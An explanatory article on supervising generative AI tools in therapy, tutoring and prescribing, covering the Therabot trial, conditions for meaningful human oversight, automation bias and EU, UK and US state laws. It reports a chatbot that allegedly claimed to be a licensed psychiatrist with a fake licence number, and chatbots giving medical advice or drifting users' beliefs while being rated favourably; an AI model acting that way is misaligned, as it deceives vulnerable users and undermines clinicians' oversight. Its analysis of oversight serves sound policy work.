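# Expert supervision of AI tools used in interventions: what meaningful oversight requires in practice

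## What expert supervision of AI-run interventions means and why it is asked for

Expert supervision of an AI tool means that a person trained in the relevant field checks what the tool produces while it is in use, corrects or stops what is wrong, and takes responsibility for the result. People now use generative AI, software that writes new text in reply to what they type, in psychotherapy, teaching and medical care. Policymakers and developers commonly propose expert supervision as a safeguard for these uses.

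An intervention is a planned action meant to change a person's health, behaviour, learning or circumstances. Examples include a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, a set of exercises for a pupil who struggles with fractions, and the renewal of a prescription. A chatbot that only gives out a clinic's opening hours does not deliver an intervention. The recipient is the patient, client, pupil or other person the intervention is for, and the supervisor is the named expert who reviews the AI tool's outputs.

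### Tools that suggest an intervention and tools that run one

Some AI tools only make suggestions, and a person decides what to do with them and delivers the intervention. Others run the intervention, meaning that what the software writes goes straight to the recipient. Therabot, a therapy app from Dartmouth College in the United States, is one of these. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), a person can type how they are feeling at any hour, and the app answers with open-ended text, drawing on training material that the researchers developed from current psychotherapy practice. If the app detects talk of suicide, it shows a button for calling an emergency or crisis line. A therapy tool that only makes suggestions might instead read a therapist's session notes and propose a homework exercise, which the therapist could give, change or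 drop.

The same split appears in other fields. In tutoring, a tool might mark a pupil's homework and propose next week's exercises to the teacher, or it might teach the pupil by chat and choose each new problem based on the last answer. In prescribing, a tool might draft a renewal for a blood-pressure medicine and put it in a doctor's queue, or it might question the patient and send the renewal to the pharmacy without involving a doctor.

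When an AI tool only makes suggestions, a person already decides what reaches the recipient. According to an interview in the Society of Behavioral Medicine's newsletter on using generative AI to design behaviour-change interventions, the result depends on that person's expertise. The protection can also weaken if the person barely checks the suggestions, as when a doctor clicks through forty drafted prescription renewals in a morning but is still formally the prescriber. When a tool runs the intervention itself, nobody is in that position unless someone is assigned to it. The definition of human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement. Oversight must be deliberate, and an organisation has to assign particular people to it and train them.

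### The argument for supervision

The usual case for putting an expert there runs like this:

1. The tool's outputs are open-ended, so nobody can test them all beforehand.
2. Faulty outputs can be fluent, and recipients are badly placed to spot them.
3. Some of those faults can do serious harm.
4. Experts in the field can recognise faulty outputs when they review them.
5. Therefore experts should supervise such tools closely.

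Premises 1 to 3 explain why a safeguard is needed, and premise 4 explains why that safeguard should be experts. Premise 4 is the premise that must be tested against the evidence.

Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who was first author of the Therabot trial, summed up premise 1: "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back." Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that long generated text often has no single correct answer to check it against. They also argue that testing before release cannot cover every failure of an AI agent (software that carries out many steps on its own), because agents are built to be flexible and developers cannot list everything they might do. Their position paper is about agents in general, and a chatbot that only replies is simpler, but a conversation is open-ended in much the same way. Testing does give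 an estimate of how often a tool goes wrong. Dartmouth reports that in evaluations of early versions of Therabot, more than 90% of replies were consistent with good therapeutic practice, which was enough for the team to go ahead with a trial. The remaining replies, fewer than one in ten, were not, and nobody could know in advance which patients would get replies like those.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, a guide for primary care providers (Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues, 2026), supports premise 2. It warns that patients may mistake the output of generative AI for professional advice and be unable to judge its accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues point to studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was right. Recipients' satisfaction is also an unreliable guide to whether something has gone wrong. The same paper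 cites research on real conversations with the chatbot Claude in which users' beliefs or actions drifted away from reality while the users rated the conversations favourably. Participants in the Therabot trial reported about as much trust in the app as patients report in a human therapist. That trust probably helps the therapy, but it also makes patients less likely to question a bad reply.

The evidence for premise 3 is uneven. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (an LLM, or large language model, is the type of model behind such chatbots) gathered 119 articles. The conceptual papers among them discuss the risk to people who are suicidal or psychotic. Vignette studies, which compare a chatbot's replies to written cases with clinical standards, found inappropriate replies. Problematic chatbot use is correlated with mental health symptoms, but unwell people may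 simply turn to chatbots more. Clarke's *Psychologists issue warning over AI chatbots giving ‘harmful’ mental health advice* reports a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists in which 88% raised concerns about the lack of clinical oversight. The poll measures only concern, and the people polled have a professional stake in the answer. But premise 3 requires only that serious harm can happen, not that it happens often, and this is hard to deny for a tool that talks to people in crisis. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's summary of the Therabot trial, reports that staff had to step in 15 times over safety concerns such as a participant's expressing suicidal thoughts, when a bad reply could matter most.

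On premise 4, staff in the same trial corrected the app 13 times, for instance after it had given medical advice. Experts evidently catch some faults, but the count does not show how many they missed. About 95% of the 106 people in the Therabot group used the app, and they sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in total. If the app answered each message once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000, whereas in early versions up to one reply in ten fell short of good practice. The app may have improved enormously between those versions and the trial, or staff may have corrected only what looked dangerous and let mediocre replies pass, or they may have overlooked many faults.

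Research on other kinds of automation also gives mixed evidence on whether human oversight catches errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites cases in which human operators identified a system's errors and others in which people relied on the system and let errors through. There is also direct evidence of health care experts approving wrong outputs. The paper also reports critics' objection that developers often build these systems hoping to outperform human experts, who are then asked to catch the systems' mistakes.

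Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the benefits of supervision also outweigh its drawbacks. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, says the United States averages 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. If every reply must wait for one of those providers, most of the 1,600 will wait a long time, and for some of them an unsupervised chatbot might be better than nothing. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* describes one possible response, in which regulators would treat use without a clinician like "over-the-counter" therapy and check, for example, whether the product's claims are valid. Some chatbots effectively have this status already, without formal approval or rigorous testing, and the Academy finds that providers and experts disagree about whether this is acceptable.

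The comparison with medicines is weak in one respect. Every packet of an over-the-counter painkiller holds the same pill, so buyers can know what is inside from tests done before sale. Under Premise 1, this is not true of a chatbot. Heinz accepts the conclusion, at least for now, because he holds that no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health.

### Oversight, control and the moment of review

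In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "supervision" as a collective term for control and oversight. They object that regulators and researchers use these two words as if they meant the same thing. In their usage, control is operational. It happens before or during the tool's operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance. It finds failures, repairs them where possible and gives people reasons to avoid the next one.

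The distinction matters to anyone setting up a service, because oversight in this narrow sense cannot prevent harm unless it leads to some control. If a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice on Monday and a psychologist discovers it on Friday, the psychologist has overseen the chatbot, but the patient has had the advice for four days. Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" more broadly, to mean both monitoring and intervening, often shared among several people. From here on, "oversight" has this broad sense and covers the whole arrangement of supervisors, rules, records and audits around a tool.

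Within such an arrangement a supervisor can come in at different moments.

- Approval before delivery: no output reaches the recipient until a supervisor has accepted, edited or replaced it. Manheim and Homewood would file this under control.
- Live monitoring: a supervisor watches the exchange as it happens and can step in. Their two categories blur at this point, since they count the watching as a form of oversight and the stepping in as control.
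- Retrospective audit: supervisors check outputs, or a sample of them, after delivery. What they find may protect later recipients, and sometimes they can still repair the damage to the first one.

Engineers have related terms for the first two. In *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026) distinguish a human "in the loop", whose participation the system needs to function, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and may intervene.

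Whenever review takes place, it depends on someone noticing the fault. Manheim and Homewood call the ability to detect failures the one thing oversight cannot do without, and they suggest coverage × detection × remediation as a rough measure where nothing better exists. For a chatbot, coverage is the share of messages that someone reviews, detection is the share of faulty reviewed messages that the reviewer notices, and remediation is the share of noticed faults that someone corrects in time. Because the three are multiplied, the result is zero if any one of them is zero, even if an excellent reviewer finds the faults but nobody corrects them.

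### An invented service

A hypothetical case makes the quantities easier to handle. Suppose a clinic offers a chatbot that treats anxiety by leading patients through therapy exercises. The service does not exist, and all its figures are invented:

- it has 300 patients;
- the chatbot sends 3,600 messages a day, or 12 to each patient;
- 1% of the messages, 36 a day, are faulty, meaning that a competent therapist who knew the patient would not have let them go out;
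- a quick review of one message takes a supervisor 20 seconds;
- a quick review catches 60% of the faulty messages (the detection rate).

The message volume is realistic enough, since Therabot's users sent 260 messages over 24 days of use on average, or about 11 a day. No comparable data supports the fault rate or the detection rate, so a real service would have to measure its own.

Suppose first that supervisors review every message before delivery and repair every fault they notice. Coverage is 1, detection 0.6 and remediation 1, so the product is 0.6. They stop about 22 of the day's 36 faulty messages, and about 14 reach patients. If they review only a random half of the messages, the product falls to 0.3 and they stop about 11. The clinic could have used a test before launch to estimate that about 36 messages a day would be faulty, but not to identify which ones.

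Using a single figure of 60% is a simplification, because crude mistakes are easier to catch than plausible ones. The 14 faulty messages that get through would therefore not be a random sample of the 36, and they might include some of the worst.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Oversight is meaningful when a competent person has the information, time and authority to change the outcome, and does so when it is wrong. Nominal review formally exists but has little chance of changing a wrong output. Manheim and Homewood describe systems whose designers include a human "to check a box" without giving that person any means of affecting the result. Lawmakers have their own tests of whether a person's involvement is real. Sterz and colleagues offer a philosophical test, which helps identify where a particular arrangement fails.

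They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and conclude that an oversight person is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a difference to the relevant part of the world. How much is enough depends on the tool. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants it may be enough that someone can disregard the ranking and report the problem. Sterz and colleagues warn in particular of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the supervisor's actions by default. In the invented service, a psychologist who can only flag messages in a log that nobody reads has a pseudo-option. If her only real choice is to shut down the chatbot for all 300 patients, she does have causal power in their sense, since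 they count an unattractive option as a real one. However, she is unlikely to shut it down over one clumsy reply, so patients will still receive such replies.

Epistemic access means that the supervisor has sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the tool is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it and what would happen if she did. For example, if the chatbot praises a patient for eating lightly before a stressful meeting, the remark is harmless for most patients but may harm someone with an eating disorder. A supervisor who sees the message without the patient's history will approve it, however expert she is. Epistemic access also requires time, because a few seconds may not be enough to take in what is on the screen.

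Self-control is the capacity to decide on any of the available courses of action and to follow through. Drunkenness, severe lack of sleep or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues say that oversight becomes ineffective if the job is so uneventful that a normal person cannot help letting her mind wander. In an education exercise reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check how OpenAI's o4-mini model had graded 82 test answers, or just under 15 seconds an answer. Many went through the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study was qualitative and involved four small groups, so it shows how such work feels but does not estimate how many errors people miss.

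The best-known threat to a supervisor's attention is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine did not point out. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias becomes more likely as the system becomes more reliable, because it is then reasonable to attend to other work. The invented chatbot is right 99 times in 100, so a supervisor who approves everything unread will be too. If nothing bad happens for a while, she may develop what psychologists have called "learned carelessness". Her record will look excellent from the outside, even though she has approved all 36 of the day's faulty messages.

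The fourth condition is fitting intentions. The supervisor has to want to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to the other interests involved. Ill will is the extreme case, but ordinary conflicts of interest are probably more common. A clinic manager who must both check messages and keep the queue moving has a reason to approve messages without checking them carefully. A supervisor who has to file a report every time she overrides the tool has a similar reason to accept its output. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may not override a tool if they expect to have no good explanation for doing so. Review by supervisors with such conflicts can meet the other three conditions and still change very little.

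Sterz and colleagues leave competence off the list because its effect comes through the listed conditions. A competent person is more likely to know enough, to stay in command of her own actions and to use her power well, but an expert who does not meet the conditions is still ineffective. Words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" make the test deliberately vague because different settings need different amounts of each thing, and Sterz and colleagues do not try to settle how much is enough. The test also does not yield a detection rate. Someone can use it to show that a review is nominal because a condition is missing, but to show that a review catches faults they would have to count faults.

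The conditions also affect who can be blamed. On this account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to a risk is morally responsible for dealing with it, and she is effective if she also has fitting intentions. A supervisor who lacks any one of the three is therefore not morally responsible for a fault she misses, even if her job description says she is. Gaube and colleagues regard this mismatch as the most serious failure of oversight, because it assigns people responsibility for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, and gives everyone else the impression that a human is in control. In the invented service, this would happen if the psychologist's name appeared under every message but her corrections arrived after the patient had read it.

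## What laws require of the person who supervises

A psychologist who cannot change the messages sent under her name is not overseeing them effectively. Her clinic may still be complying with the law, depending on the country and, in the United States, the state. European data protection law restricts important decisions in which no human has really taken part. The EU's newer AI Act regulates the tool and the organisation that uses it. American states mostly rely on professional licensing, which allows only qualified people to practise therapy or medicine.

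### Token involvement under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, governs how organisations use personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that the person explicitly consents to, that are necessary for a contract, or that a law authorises. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must at least let the person put their case to a human and contest the decision. If a decision uses health data, the only exceptions are explicit consent and laws that serve a substantial public interest.

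The word "solely" leaves a loophole. A clinic could have a doctor click "approve" on every prescription renewal the software proposes, then claim that a doctor made each decision. The Article 29 Working Party, a body of national regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, tried to close the loophole in its 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making. According to the guidelines, human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". It must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data. If a person routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result, Article 22 still applies. The regulators also expect an organisation to record in its data protection impact assessment how far people are involved in the decision and at what stage.

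The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculated a score, and a bank formally decided whether to lend. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a court might treat software's proposals on renewals as automated decisions if a clinic's doctors almost always follow them.

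However, Article 22 covers only decisions, and much of therapy or tutoring involves no such decisions. Refusing to renew a prescription probably affects a patient significantly enough to count, but a single reply in a conversation about anxiety probably does not, even though a bad reply can do harm. A clinic could therefore let a chatbot send thousands of messages that nobody reads without breaching Article 22, and would need a human only when the software decides that a patient should leave treatment.

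### Competence, authority and automation bias in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) directly addresses the supervisor's position, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that evaluates what pupils have learned, including when the results steer their further learning, so a tutoring tool that marks homework and picks the next exercises may well qualify. As adopted in 2024, the Act also classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale, as software that guides or delivers treatment usually does. A chatbot sold for general wellbeing may fall into neither group.

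Article 14 requires the company that develops the system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of what the Act calls "automation bias". Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or school, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", give them the support they need, and keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months.

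Most of these requirements match the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. The power to override is a form of causal power, and understanding the system is part of epistemic access. Time to review is at best implied in "necessary support", and fitting intentions are not mentioned. The rule on automation bias is also weaker than it looks, because a doctor can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. A hospital could train its doctors about the bias for an hour and never find out whether they accepted fewer wrong outputs afterwards.

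The legislators wrote a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. In general, two competent people must separately verify each match before anyone acts on it, and the logs must identify the two verifiers. There is no such rule for therapy, prescribing or teaching.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as education, and in August 2027 for medical devices and other regulated products. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and, according to the National Law Review's report of that month, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, a European clinic that wants to know whether its review is sufficient must look mainly to the GDPR and the rules of its own professions.

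### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22, which covers automated decisions. Under the new provisions, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what does and does not count as meaningful.

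The Act gives organisations more freedom to automate decisions. A tutoring company that uses no sensitive data can now let software make significant decisions about pupils if it informs them and lets them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restriction still largely applies to health data, so a clinic has good reason to care whether its doctors' involvement is meaningful.

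The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, published its *Guidance on AI and data protection* before the Act and put it under review when the Act passed. Under the guidance, reviewers must actively check a recommendation, weigh it against other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The Article 29 Working Party had attached the same consequence to routine approval, but the ICO also expects organisations to monitor how often reviewers accept or reject the system's output, and why.

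### Illinois and Colorado

State licensing boards can act against some chatbots without any new law. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint against Character Technologies, alleging that a chatbot named Emilie had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and had given a fake licence number. *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, calls this the first case in which a state medical board has accused a chatbot of practising medicine. But these older licensing laws only determine who may practise, and several states have passed separate laws on what a licensed therapist must do with a tool's output.

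Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* has been in force since August 2025. It allows licensed professionals to use AI for administrative tasks, such as scheduling, and for "supplementary support", such as preparing therapy notes, if they keep full responsibility for the outputs. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication". AI may draft treatment plans only with "review and approval by the licensed professional". The state can fine anyone who breaks these rules up to $10,000 per violation.

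Colorado's law is similar but treats conversation differently. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) makes therapists responsible for reviewing any AI output they use for administrative or supplementary support, and also requires "review and approval" of treatment plans. AI may take part in therapeutic communication only with "synchronous, real-time interaction" between the therapist, the AI system and the client, which by definition excludes review "after the interaction has occurred". The law took effect on 12 August 2026, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026).

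Illinois would not let a licensed psychologist run the chatbot in the invented anxiety service. It is less clear whether she could have the software draft replies for her to approve and send, because the permitted kinds of support exclude therapeutic communication. In Colorado she could use the chatbot while she took part in the conversation herself. Reading the day's 3,600 messages in the evening would not satisfy the law. Approving each message from a queue would ensure that no message reached a patient unread, but it probably would not satisfy the law either, because she and the patient would not be interacting at the same time. Even watching the chat silently might fall short, since the definition calls for "active participation". Colorado in effect requires live participation for conversations and approval before use for treatment plans.

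Both laws exempt many tools. Illinois exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. Colorado exempts a long list of products, including coaching, breathing exercises and "therapeutic homework", provided that they do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. Colorado also allows research under an ethics board, so a trial like Therabot's could still take place there. Because of the self-help exemption, a company that employs no psychologist can offer a chatbot as a wellness tool without supervision, while a psychologist who adds a similar chatbot to her patients' treatment must join every conversation. Patients would then lose expert review even though an expert was willing to provide it. A plausible defense of the law is that people rely more heavily on something they receive as treatment, but earlier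 evidence on Therabot suggests that people can come to trust an app about as much as a therapist.

### Nevada and Utah

Other states differ on whether AI may produce clinical output for a therapist to review. According to an analysis of state laws in the National Law Review (2026), Nevada generally bars psychotherapists from using AI for anything beyond administrative tasks, so there should be little or no clinical output to supervise. It also prohibits companies from making AI mental health chatbots available. Rhode Island does not let therapists use AI to determine treatment plans, with limited exceptions, whereas Maine permits AI-drafted plans that a clinician reviews and approves.

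Utah expressly permits mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI. Its 2025 statute does not require a clinician to read what the chatbot writes, but it encourages companies to involve licensed therapists. A company gains a defence against certain claims of unlicensed practice if it files a safety policy with the state, follows it, documents how it built the chatbot, and has licensed therapists take part in development and review. The therapists help develop and review the product as a whole, so a faulty message could still reach a patient without any therapist having seen it. For prescriptions, Utah has separate pilots in which doctors' review decreases in phases.

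Lawyers' summaries of these laws sometimes disagree. Holland & Knight list Colorado and Tennessee among the states that banned AI therapy chatbots in 2026. According to the National Law Review's analysis, both states prohibit companies only from presenting AI as a therapist. The Colorado act's text supports the second reading for companies, since its rule about real-time participation applies to therapists and others who may lawfully provide psychotherapy. Anyone setting up a service should therefore read the act itself.

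### California's duty to preserve judgement

California's AB 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, applies to health care in general. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices to "take reasonable steps" so that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when an AI recommendation informs a patient's care. It also bars them from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that legally requires a licence.

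The April version of the bill, which the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) summarised for its May meeting, was stricter. It would have required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of such a system, and that a professional "exercises" independent judgement when approving one. In the successive drafts collected in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), legislators first replaced "exercises" with "retains the ability to exercise". They later removed the ban on decisions based solely on the output and reduced the facilities' duty to a duty to take reasonable steps.

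The change affects review that exists only on paper. Suppose a doctor approves forty drafted renewals in a morning without opening any of the patients' files. Her clinic would have broken the law under the April wording, because she exercised no judgement, but it may well have complied with the enacted wording, because she was able to exercise judgement and chose not to. Holland & Knight describe AB 1979 as requiring providers to exercise independent judgement, but the statute's wording does not go that far. It still has some force against employers. If a clinic gave the doctor ten seconds per renewal, or disciplined her whenever she rejected one, she could argue that it had taken away her ability to exercise judgement.

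The ban on AI that works "independently" is also open to interpretation because the statute does not define the word. A clinic that lets software renew prescriptions and has a doctor check a sample each week might claim that these checks mean the software does not work independently. A licensing board could reply that no doctor was involved when the software sent a prescription to the pharmacy.

AB 2575 would have dealt with the supervisor's authority more directly, but Newsom vetoed it. According to the *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill, it would have let workers who provide direct patient care override such a system, and would have prohibited a hospital from taking adverse action against them even when a patient was harmed. A committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses several kinds of therapist, worried that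 the bill would relieve employees of professional accountability. Legislators then added that workers must still meet the standard of care and use independent judgement.

### The veto of SB 903

California nearly adopted therapy rules like those of Illinois. SB 903, by Senator Steve Padilla, passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, the day he signed AB 1979.

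Padilla wanted AI to be used for administration and to support clinicians, but not to practise psychotherapy. *SB 903* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, lists associations of psychologists and family therapists and the National Union of Healthcare Workers among the co-sponsors. Supporters argued that chatbots can give inaccurate information or mishandle a crisis. They also wanted to protect licensed professionals from losing work to AI, so they had a professional stake, like the psychologists in the British poll.

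The union had in mind a screening tool at the health care company Kaiser Permanente. In a complaint to state regulators, it alleged that the tool turns patients' answers to a multiple-choice questionnaire into care recommendations so quickly that a licensed professional is unlikely to be reviewing the answers. Kaiser replied that the tool "does not use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions, or determine medical necessity". According to a CalMatters news report carried by WTOP, it was unclear whether SB 903 would have covered the tool.

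The bill's opponents included TechNet, the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association. TechNet, which represents technology companies, objected that the bill put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that help patients reach care faster. Others complained that clinicians would constantly have to sign off on routine AI activity.

The bill already contained concessions. The June version prohibited AI from making independent therapeutic decisions, detecting emotions or assessing how urgently someone needed care. The final version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), allowed all of these with "review and approval by a licensed professional". It also allowed software to give patients a standard questionnaire, score it by the standard rules and pass the score to a professional without prior approval. Acting on the score still required approval. If a patient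 scored 18 on a depression questionnaire, the software could send the number to a psychologist, but a professional had to approve before it could put the patient on the routine waiting list.

Newsom objected to this remaining requirement. In his veto message, quoted in the National Law Review's analysis, he said that the bill would limit clinicians' use of tools by "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval". His objection is partly about workload, and it has some force on safety grounds too, since a psychologist who must approve hundreds of routine determinations a day may stop reading them. But it does not show that review is unnecessary. A patient with thoughts of suicide whom software wrongly sends to the routine waiting list may wait weeks, probably without knowing that anything has gone wrong. A narrower bill could require prior approval only when the software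 proposes less urgent care than some fixed rule would give.

Newsom supported the aims of both vetoed bills and urged the legislature to return to them, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). Padilla has said he will reintroduce his bill in the session that opens on 7 December 2026.

### The Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software that counts as a device. Its digital health advisory committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. According to the National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026), the agency warned at the meeting that such products might fail to detect suicidal thoughts, misidentify symptoms, or lead users to form unhealthy attachments to the software. The committee discussed which products need authorisation, what evidence their makers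 should supply, and how makers should monitor products that change after release. In July 2026 the FDA's guidance still contained nothing definitive on generative AI.

Federal law has a clearer test for tools that only make suggestions to clinicians. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets a health care professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them. In its 2022 guidance, revised in January 2026, the FDA recommended that developers tell clinicians what data the software uses, in general terms how its method works, and how well it performed in validation. The FDA also came closer than any of the other authorities here to making the supervisor's time a condition. It reasoned that a clinician facing an urgent decision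 is unlikely to have time for an independent review, so software for such decisions does not qualify for the exclusion.

The test is whether the clinician can review the basis of a recommendation, so the software still qualifies if she never does. A language model can write a fluent justification that does not reflect how it produced the recommendation, so a clinician who carefully checks the justification may not have reviewed the actual basis. Her review is more reliable if she can check the recommendation against the patient's record and a published guideline. Patient-facing software cannot use this exclusion, which covers only recommendations to professionals. Many developers avoid FDA review in a different way, by presenting their products as general wellness aids.

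### A reviewer who approves everything

Suppose a tool drafts treatment plans and a licensed psychologist approves every one unread. In Illinois and Colorado she is breaking the law on any natural reading, because the plans need review as well as approval. But neither act defines review, sets a minimum time for it or requires a record of it, so the clinic's files would show only a licensed professional's approval on every plan. The Illinois authorities can investigate only if someone suspects a violation. In California the clinic has a good defence if she could have rejected the plans. In the EU a regulator could conclude that the plans that count as significant decisions were solely automated. The GDPR requires the clinic to be able to demonstrate compliance, but the regulator would still have to ask for the evidence.

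An organisation that followed the ICO's guidance would have the best chance of noticing the psychologist who reads nothing, because it would count how often she rejected or changed a plan. Counting works well only at high volumes. In the invented service, 1% of outputs are faulty and a supervisor who reads them catches 60% of the faults, so that supervisor would correct 0.6% of all outputs. In a sample of 200, she would have about a 30% chance of correcting none (0.994 to the power of 200) and would look just like the psychologist who reads nothing. That chance falls to 5% only when the sample reaches about 500. A clinic with 3,600 messages a day has that many within a morning, but a psychologist who receives five treatment plans a week needs about two years. A psychologist who reads nothing could also escape notice by changing a word now and then.

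None of these laws would therefore reliably expose her. To do that, an organisation would have to collect evidence that none of them requires, such as how long she had each plan open and whether she stops plans known to be faulty. The table sets out what each law specifies, read with any guidance from its regulator.

| Law | Expertise | Timing of review | Authority | Time available | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
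| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Competence to change the decision | As part of making the decision | To change the decision | Not specified | Degree and stage of human involvement |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU, from December 2027 or August 2028) | Necessary competence and training | While the system is in use | To disregard, override or stop | Not specified, unless part of "necessary support" | System logs for at least six months |
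| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Competence to go against the output | As part of making the decision | To go against the output | Not specified | How often and why reviewers accept or reject outputs |
| Illinois act (2025) | State licence | Before use of a treatment plan; AI may not conduct therapeutic communication | To approve or withhold approval | Not specified | None of the review |
| Colorado HB26-1195 | State licence, registration or other legal permission to practise | Live participation in conversations; before use of a treatment plan | To approve or withhold approval | Not specified | None of the review |
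| California AB 1979 (from January 2027) | State licence | Whenever AI output informs care | Ability to use independent judgement | Not specified | None of the review |
| Nevada (2025) | State licence | AI generally limited to administrative tasks | Not applicable to clinical output | Not applicable to clinical output | Not applicable to clinical output |
| Utah chatbot law (2025) | Therapists' involvement in development supports a legal defence | No review of individual messages | Not specified | Not specified | Safety policy and development documents, for the defence |
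| Federal decision-support exclusion (US) | Health care professional | Before the clinical decision | Need not rely primarily on the output | FDA guidance excludes software for urgent decisions | None of the review |

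## Choosing the point at which a person reviews the tool's output

Outside states such as Colorado and Illinois, most laws do not specify when a person must review the tool's output, so the organisation that sets up the supervision has to decide. It can have a supervisor approve output before delivery, monitor it live or audit it afterwards. It can also use a filter, software that checks every output and flags suspicious ones for a supervisor.

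### Four questions

One tool often produces several kinds of output. A therapy chatbot may suggest a breathing exercise and minutes later propose ending a patient's treatment, and there is no reason to review both in the same way. It helps to list the kinds of output first and then ask four questions about each.

1. How bad is the worst fault? If it would only waste a few minutes, as when a tutoring tool sets an exercise that is too easy, auditing a sample afterwards is enough. If it could do serious harm, the other questions matter.
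2. Can someone undo it in time? If software renews a prescription at the wrong dose, a pharmacist can still stop it until the patient collects the medicine, so a supervisor may review the renewal after it goes out, provided she does so before then. Nobody can take back a reply that encourages a suicidal person to act. For faults like that, a person should see the output before the recipient does.
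3. How fast must the reply come? A treatment plan can wait a day for approval, but a patient who writes during a panic attack cannot. If the reply is urgent, the realistic choices are live monitoring and a filter that holds back only the suspicious replies.
4. Can an expert see the fault in the output alone? A tutor can spot a wrong sum at a glance. Other faults show only against the patient's history, like the chatbot's praise for eating lightly. In such cases a psychologist needs the conversation and the patient's record, whenever she reviews. If the record would not reveal the problem either, approval offers little protection, and someone has to ask the patient how things are going.

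The answers can conflict. A reply to someone in crisis may be urgent, irreversible and dangerous if wrong. In that case, live monitoring by a person who can take over is the only suitable option of these arrangements. If the organisation cannot staff this monitoring, the tool should hand such conversations to a human service. In other cases, the organisation can let the tool deliver some output immediately and hold the rest for review. Google's research system g-AMIE, for example, interviews patients without waiting for anyone, but a doctor signs off its advice after the consultation.

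Nobody yet knows how bad a new tool's worst fault is. The cautious course is to assume it is serious, start by having a person approve output before delivery, and relax the review in stages as evidence comes in.

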